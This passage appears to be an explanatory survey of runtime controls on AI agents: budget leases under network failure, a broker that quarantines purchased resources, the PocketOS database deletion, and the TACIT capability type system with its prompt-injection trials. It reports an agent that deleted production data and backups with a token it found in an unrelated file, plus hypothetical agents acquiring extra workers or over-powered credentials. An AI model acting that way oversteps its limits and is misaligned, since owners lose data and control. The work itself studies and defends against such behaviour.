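Each reservation is a lease, so if the worker holding it disappears, another worker can use the money. Pollard claims exact safety only for calls that keep their lease until they settle, and it reports late completions separately. In the example with A and B, it would therefore report the third payment after the payment had happened.

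### Budgets across a broken network

A network failure can divide a system into parts that still work but can't communicate. Suppose one unit remains and two branches, p and q, both know about it when the connection fails. The owner wants either branch to be able to spend the unit, and wants it spent only once. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both:

1. If only p receives a request, p must approve it, because the unit is unspent and p can't ask q.
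2. If only q receives a request, q must approve it for the same reason.
3. If both receive requests, p has exactly the information it had in the first case and q has exactly what it had in the second. Both approve, and one unit pays for two effects.

Random choices don't help, because any choices that lead each branch to approve on its own can also occur together.

The mistake may not show in the final balance. If both branches start with a shared balance of one and each subtracts one, the two copies match when the connection returns. Both show a plausible balance of zero, although there have been two payments.

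The solution is to assign each unit of the budget to a branch before the failure. Each branch can then spend its own share without asking anyone, and the shares together never exceed the budget. However, some money can sit idle. If five branches each get $20 of a $100 budget, a branch must refuse a $30 payment during a network failure, even if the other four have spent nothing. Khan's three-way split, which left every worker with too little for a single call, is an extreme case. Giving larger shares to busier branches or moving money before a planned disconnection can reduce the waste, but both require guessing where the money will be needed.

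Moving money between branches raises the timeout problem again. A branch that sends $10 to another and gets no reply can't take the $10 back, because the other branch may have received it. Zhu and Wang keep the money in transit until a shared record is marked either "accepted" or "cancelled", and that record can change only once. The receiving branch must also recognise a repeated transfer message, or a retry would give it $20.

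Suppose two workers each report $20 left over at the end of a job, and a third agent collects their results. If both reports refer to the same $20, adding them creates $20 that nobody issued. The protocol therefore combines budgets only if they have no units in common, and it uses up the old budgets in the same step.

These rules apply to each original grant separately. If the issuer accidentally signs two $500 grants for the same account, both ledgers can balance while agents spend $1,000. Preventing this also requires a limit on the issuer.

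### Model checks, forced crashes and broken variants

Zhu and Wang support the design with written proofs and several kinds of tests. They checked the payment protocol with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. With two budget units and two workers, it found 16,592 distinct states and no violations. A model of splitting and combining budgets had 21 states and also passed.

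They then deliberately broke the rules by allowing refunds after a timeout, and the checker quickly found an unsafe refund. In a second version of the model, written in JavaScript, the unsafe refund took three steps to reach, and the late payment with nothing to cover it took five. They also let the system combine budgets using old certificates without checking for overlap, which turned four units into eight. That variant removed two safeguards at once, so it doesn't show that each one is necessary.

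A working prototype ran the ledger and gateway as separate programs with their own databases. Across ten schedules of events, the researchers forcibly killed programs nine times, at points such as just before and just after the gateway saved its acceptance. A separate checker, which shared no code with the protocol, examined the saved records and found no violations, but it did detect the unsafe variant that refunds budget after a timeout. This is useful evidence that the order of database writes survives these crashes, though the researchers chose the ten schedules themselves.

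The payment model's check that the budget always adds up is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model gives each unit exactly one location by construction and so can't represent a unit that exists in two places. The written proof covers that possibility, but nobody has checked it by machine. The JavaScript version found the same number of states, but it encodes the same design and could contain the same mistakes.

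Zhu and Wang didn't use the prototype to test moving budgets between databases or combining them, and the tests used no real payment provider or language model. They haven't measured how often late payments follow timeout refunds in practice, so the tests can't show how much money the protocol would save. They don't claim that anyone uses the protocol in production, and they haven't released the code. Both work for Accentrust, a company that develops agent-governance technology.

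The proofs also assume complete mediation, so they don't cover a worker that pays the bank directly with its own copy of the key.

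## Resources reached through other credentials or with more power than recorded

A ledger can match every payment to its own reservation and still not record what the agent can do with the things it buys. A rented server, a login or a second agent lets its holder act later, and those actions can do far more damage than one would expect from the purchase price. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give three examples in which the money is fully accounted for but the agent ends up with more power than its owner allowed.

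### Three purchases that pass every payment check

In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated server that can only read data. It orders that server, the provider charges $20, and the receipt matches the order. But the server comes with an administrator's credential that also gives access to outside networks.

In another case, the owner allows one active worker, but the agent registers four under four account names. The workers are free, so the budget never changes.

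In the third example, the owner allows one working credential at a time. The agent buys one, gets a refund and buys another. The provider issues the refund without disabling the first credential, so both work.

| Example | What the payment records show | What the owner allowed | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $20 spent, correct receipt | One isolated, read-only server | Administrator rights and network access |
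| Free workers | $0 spent, four valid registrations | One active worker | Four active workers |
| Refund | One purchase refunded, one outstanding | One working credential | Two working credentials |

An affine budget accepts the $20 purchase too:

```
let (rest, receipt) = budget.spend(20)?;
let server: ReadOnlyServer = cloud.create(&order, receipt)?;
server.run(task)?;
```

`ReadOnlyServer` is only the programmer's name for whatever the cloud company returns. The compiler can't inspect the server, which may have more power than the type records. If it does, and a token's value covers power as well as dollars, sound valuation has failed.

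In the other two examples, bounded issue fails because the agent holds more live rights than the limit allows. Linear types can help if the program represents the right thing. For example, if each registration must consume a `WorkerSlot` token and the issuer creates only one, the agent cannot register a second time under any account name. The refund is harder, because the code that handles it must not create a new slot until the old credential has stopped working.

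### Why the transaction record isn't enough

The variable z denotes all the information available to a payment monitor: the caller, the service's address, the amount, the scope of the permission, the signed purchase order, the description of the item and the receipt. The monitor is a function f that maps z to "allow" or "refuse".

Suppose the same order can result in either of two servers. One can only read data, the other has administrator rights, and the owner's limits allow only the read-only server. Both purchases produce the same z, so the monitor's decision f(z) is the same for both. Whatever function of z alone the monitor uses, it will either allow the administrator credential or block a server that the owner wanted.

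The argument is hard to dispute if identical records can lead to different powers, and cloud companies' own rules suggest that they can. As Zhu and Wang point out, AWS separates permission to launch a server from permission to give that server a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. Evidently, neither company treats permission to create a server as permission to give it whatever powers the user chooses.

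To avoid this problem, the monitor can inspect the resource after delivery, or the provider can guarantee in advance the maximum access it will come with. For example, if a cloud company guaranteed that a product never came with more than read access, the record alone would be enough for that product.

Existing protocols supply little of the missing information. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from the public specifications of four protocols for agents and commerce, and from a benchmark of AI self-replication. They checked each item for 39 pieces of information, such as who controls the resource and whether it can create others. The information was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 cases. The 39 pieces are the ones their own system needs, so it makes sense that protocols built for other purposes lack most of them. But a developer building this check from existing payment messages will have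 to get the missing information elsewhere.

The monitor also has to check everything the agent would hold after the purchase, not just each resource separately. An owner might let an agent read private customer records or publish to the web, but never hold both permissions at once. A monitor that checked each permission separately would allow both.

### Quarantine, inspection, activation and use

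The proposed remedy makes permission to buy something separate from permission to use it. A broker, a program between the agent and its providers, handles each purchase as follows:

1. The owner signs a grant that states what the agent may acquire, from whom, for what purpose and within what overall limits.
2. Before it sends an order, the broker saves the order along with an idempotency key.
3. Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
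4. A resolver, which is code written for that particular provider, asks the provider what the resource can actually do. It looks up the resource's roles, network access, expiry date and ability to create further credentials or agents. If it can't determine something, it has to assume a safe upper limit or leave the resource in quarantine.
5. The broker adds the resource to a graph of everything that the agent and its helpers hold, and checks the whole graph against the owner's limits. If the graph passes, the broker activates the resource and gives the agent a handle. The agent never sees the underlying credential.
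6. Each time the agent wants to use the handle, the broker checks the current state again and issues a single-use permit for that action. The system that carries out the action consumes the permit at the moment the action takes effect.

The broker repeats all the checks inside the database transaction that activates the resource, so activation fails if someone gives the server a stronger role just after the inspection. A uniqueness rule in the database also stops the broker from activating the same delivered item twice, which is a linear rule enforced at run time, much like CapLease's rule for approvals.

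In the server example, the resolver finds the administrator role, and the server stays in quarantine. The owner has paid $20 for something the agent can't use, but the agent has gained no power.

The broker traces the four workers' account names to the same controller. It activates one worker and refuses the next. Asking for a second grant doesn't help the agent, because the broker adds up everything held under grants with the same issuer, controller and policy version. Zhu and Wang's budget protocol, by contrast, accounted for each grant separately.

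The broker records payment, delivery and authority separately, and the refund changes only the payment record. The old credential still counts towards the limit of one until the provider proves that nobody can use it any more.

Every limit must also be downward closed, meaning that if it permits a set of powers, it permits every subset of them. "At most one worker" is such a limit. A requirement like "at least one backup server" needs a separate check, because removing a server could violate it. Taking a power away never breaks a limit, so the broker can safely disable any power that is in doubt.

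All this needs cooperation from providers. A cloud company must be able to create a server without making it usable, or the broker must be able to keep it behind a gateway. If a provider sends a working credential straight to the agent, it is too late to quarantine anything. At the last step, if the broker checks the permit and then makes an ordinary call, conditions can change in between. To prevent this, either the receiver must redeem the permit itself or the broker must make the check and the action a single step.

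### Sixty prepared cases

Zhu and Wang tested the design on a paid service, an API quota, a computing environment, a credential and a child agent, with four acceptable cases and eight unsafe ones for each. The system accepted all 20 acceptable cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones: 25 at activation, five on delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource.

They also ran six simpler monitors that used only some of the information, such as the amount paid or the scope of the permission. Each one accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. They had built the cases to satisfy these monitors, so the result illustrates the argument about transaction records but doesn't measure how often real products fail.

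The perfect scores should also be read with care, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the system and the expected answers. A second program that they wrote separately gave the same result as the first on every case and rejected all 89 records they had tampered with. This makes a coding mistake less likely, but it can't reveal kinds of attack they didn't think of. The credentials in these tests were inert, so a mistake could not have had any effect outside them.

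A smaller experiment used real containers (isolated environments for running software) on a single machine, with calls from components of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI. Both acceptable cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. A fixed script chose the calls, so no language model was trying to get around the broker.

The median time to check a complete case is about two milliseconds. This excludes durable storage and communication with a provider, which would probably take much longer.

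The largest limitation is that the proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every access goes through the broker. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands, direct network access and unregistered servers from what they claim to control. An agent that finds a working credential in a file and uses it directly bypasses the broker.

### PocketOS and a credential found on disk

This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations and payments. The coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April.

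Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of Jer Crane, the company's founder. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatched credential. Without being asked, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane said he had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't known it could delete databases.

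*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the hosting company Railway, confirms that the token was valid and gave access to everything in the account. Railway's servers carried out the request as they would have for any other program. Customers could create narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway hadn't made it obvious which token to choose.

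Crane said that the agent had also deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab said that they only looked unavailable in Railway's interface and that the company also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. Railway did recover the data, as Crane later confirmed and Tom's Hardware reported.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. A language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. But both Crane and Railway describe the access token's excessive access, so the finding about the token doesn't depend on the agent's account.

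Two premises failed because the token could do much more than its owner believed, as in the server example, and because it let the agent bypass any gate in its own program. A single-use approval for deletions would have remained unused while the agent deleted the database. There is no sign that the agent was hostile. It was trying to finish a job and used the token it found.

Quarantine at the time of purchase wouldn't have caught this, since the token was already on the machine. Inspecting the token's powers when Crane created it might have caught it, because he says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

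Railway's main fix works whichever credential the agent uses, because Railway's servers enforce it. Deletions through its API now take effect after 48 hours, and customers can undo them until then. Its website already worked this way. A delay suits deletions well, but it can't take back a secret that an agent has already sent.

Railway is also reviewing how customers choose a token's scope, and it recommends that agents use a newer connection with short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. This should leave fewer stored credentials, but it doesn't disable existing ones.

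### Letting agents act only through checked code

A more ambitious response is to stop the agent from acting directly. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write short programs in Scala 3. Their system, TACIT, compiles each program and runs it only if it passes the type checker. This is the best reply to the objection that types can't secure complete mediation, because if the agent has no other way to act, everything it tries to do goes through the type checker.

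In TACIT, a capability is a program value that grants access to something, such as a directory or the network. The type of a function lists the capabilities that the function can use. A function of type `String -> Int` uses none, while one of type `String ->{f} Unit` can use the file `f`. Here is a simplified program:

```
requestFileSystem("/project"): fs =>
  val notes = fs.access("notes.txt").read()        // accepted
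  val key = readClassified("secret/key.txt")       // arrives in a wrapper
  key.map(k => k.length)                           // accepted: uses no capability
  key.map(k => fs.access("copy.txt").write(k))     // rejected: uses fs
```

The owner has marked the `secret` folder as classified, so the agent receives its contents in a wrapper. The agent can compute with a wrapped value only by passing a function to `map`, which accepts only functions that use no capabilities. Such a function can measure the key's length but can't write the key to a file or send it anywhere, and the result stays wrapped. If the agent prints it, the model receives asterisks and the real text appears in a separate window for the user. The agent can also use a second, trusted model to summarise a secret document, and the summary is wrapped too.

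The compiler also prevents a program from keeping `fs` after the block ends. The block's result can't have a type that mentions `fs`, so a block that returns a function that keeps `fs` won't compile. TACIT bans language features that could hide a capability from the checker, such as unchecked type conversions. The library enforces other limits only while the program runs. For example, it blocks attempts to open paths outside `/project` and allows network access only to listed hosts.

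TACIT doesn't count how many times a program uses a permission. A program allowed to contact a shop can place one order or a thousand, so TACIT doesn't replace a linear or affine budget. But its library is a good place to add one, because all of the checked code's effects go through it. A payment function there could require a budget token. Odersky and colleagues mention request rate limits as a possible addition, but they haven't built them.

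### Attack results

To test the wrapper, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. In 120 trials per model, the agent had an ordinary task while text planted in the project tried to make it reveal a secret. In another 11, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. The researchers ran every trial with the secrets wrapped and again with the secrets as plain text:

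| Model | Leaks with wrapped secrets | Leaks with plain secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

The two zeros are encouraging, but only 13 of the 262 trials with plain secrets led to a leak, so the wrapper may have prevented only about that many. Some of the planted text contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets, but none of the attacks the researchers describe involved looking for compiler bugs. The rule about capabilities is a better reason for confidence because it applies to every program an agent submits, including untested ones.

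Wrapping the secrets didn't stop agents from doing their work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks correctly with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain ones, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score with plain secrets came partly from running out of time and partly from stopping to warn the user about an attack.

They also tested two other models on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for this kind of attack. Only one of 1,926 attacks was scored as a success. In that attack, the attacker had planted a hotel recommendation in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, and the attack succeeded only because the agent quoted the reviews in its answer and the benchmark counted any mention of the attacker's hotel. They didn't run the benchmark without protection, so these results don't show how many attacks TACIT stopped.

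CaMeL, a rival system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs, also let one attack through in its own published tests. The two systems differ more in how many tasks the agents completed:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
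| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The results differ more than Odersky and colleagues suggest by calling these ranges comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in every domain, by more than 28 percentage points in the workspace domain. With Gemini, each system did better in two domains, and CaMeL completed almost none of the travel tasks.

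### The cost of writing typed code

On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well writing Scala as calling tools in the usual way. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, all three models did better with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers think clearer data types and the compiler's error messages helped.

On 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The difference of five problems could easily be chance.

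Although models have been trained on little Scala code of this kind, few of their programs failed to compile in the customer-service tests. At most 7.9% of programs for any model and domain needed another attempt, and one retry was usually enough. Compilation normally takes under a second, so most of the delay from a retry comes from waiting for the model to write the program again.

### Routes that remain outside the type checker

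| Route | What has to block it |
|---|---|
| Checked code sends a wrapped secret to the network | The compiler |
| Checked code keeps a capability after its block ends | The compiler |
| Checked code opens a file outside its directory or contacts an unlisted host | TACIT's library, at run time |
| Checked code starts another program | A list of allowed commands, preferably with a sandbox |
| The agent uses other tools that don't go through TACIT | Whoever sets up the agent |
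| Checked code reveals a secret through how long it takes to run | Nothing in TACIT |
| A permitted credential has too much power at the provider | The provider, or a broker that inspects credentials |

The most serious gap for a coding agent is that it can start other programs, and the compiler's guarantees don't apply to what those programs do. Odersky and colleagues advise owners to allow only safe commands and give sbt, a build tool for Scala, as an example. But a build tool runs instructions from the project's own files, so an agent that can edit those files and start a build can run code that TACIT has never checked. An owner who allows this also needs a sandbox. The coding benchmark included shell operations, so agents had this less protected route available when they achieved their score.

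TACIT works with existing coding agents such as Claude Code, which have their own tools for reading files and running commands. If the owner adds TACIT but leaves those tools switched on, the agent can use them instead.

The guarantees also depend on the compiler and on TACIT's library. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say the restricted language they give to agents needs a further argument. Library code may also use forbidden features if its programmer marks it as safe, and the programmer can be wrong, just as programmers can be when they write Rust wrappers around C code.

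Whether TACIT would have saved PocketOS's database depends on how TACIT was set up. If the file containing the token had been outside the agent's directory, the library would have blocked the agent from opening it. If the owner had marked the file as classified, the agent would have received the token in a wrapper and couldn't have put it in a request. But if the token had been in an ordinary project file, and the list of permitted hosts had included Railway because the agent deployed software there, the agent's code would have compiled and the deletion would have gone through.

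TACIT also doesn't inspect the powers of a new server or count the workers an agent has registered. Zhu and Wang's broker does both, but it needs something to keep the agent from bypassing it. A developer could put the broker inside TACIT's library, so that the agent's code would receive only a handle for each new credential. Neither group has tested that combination.
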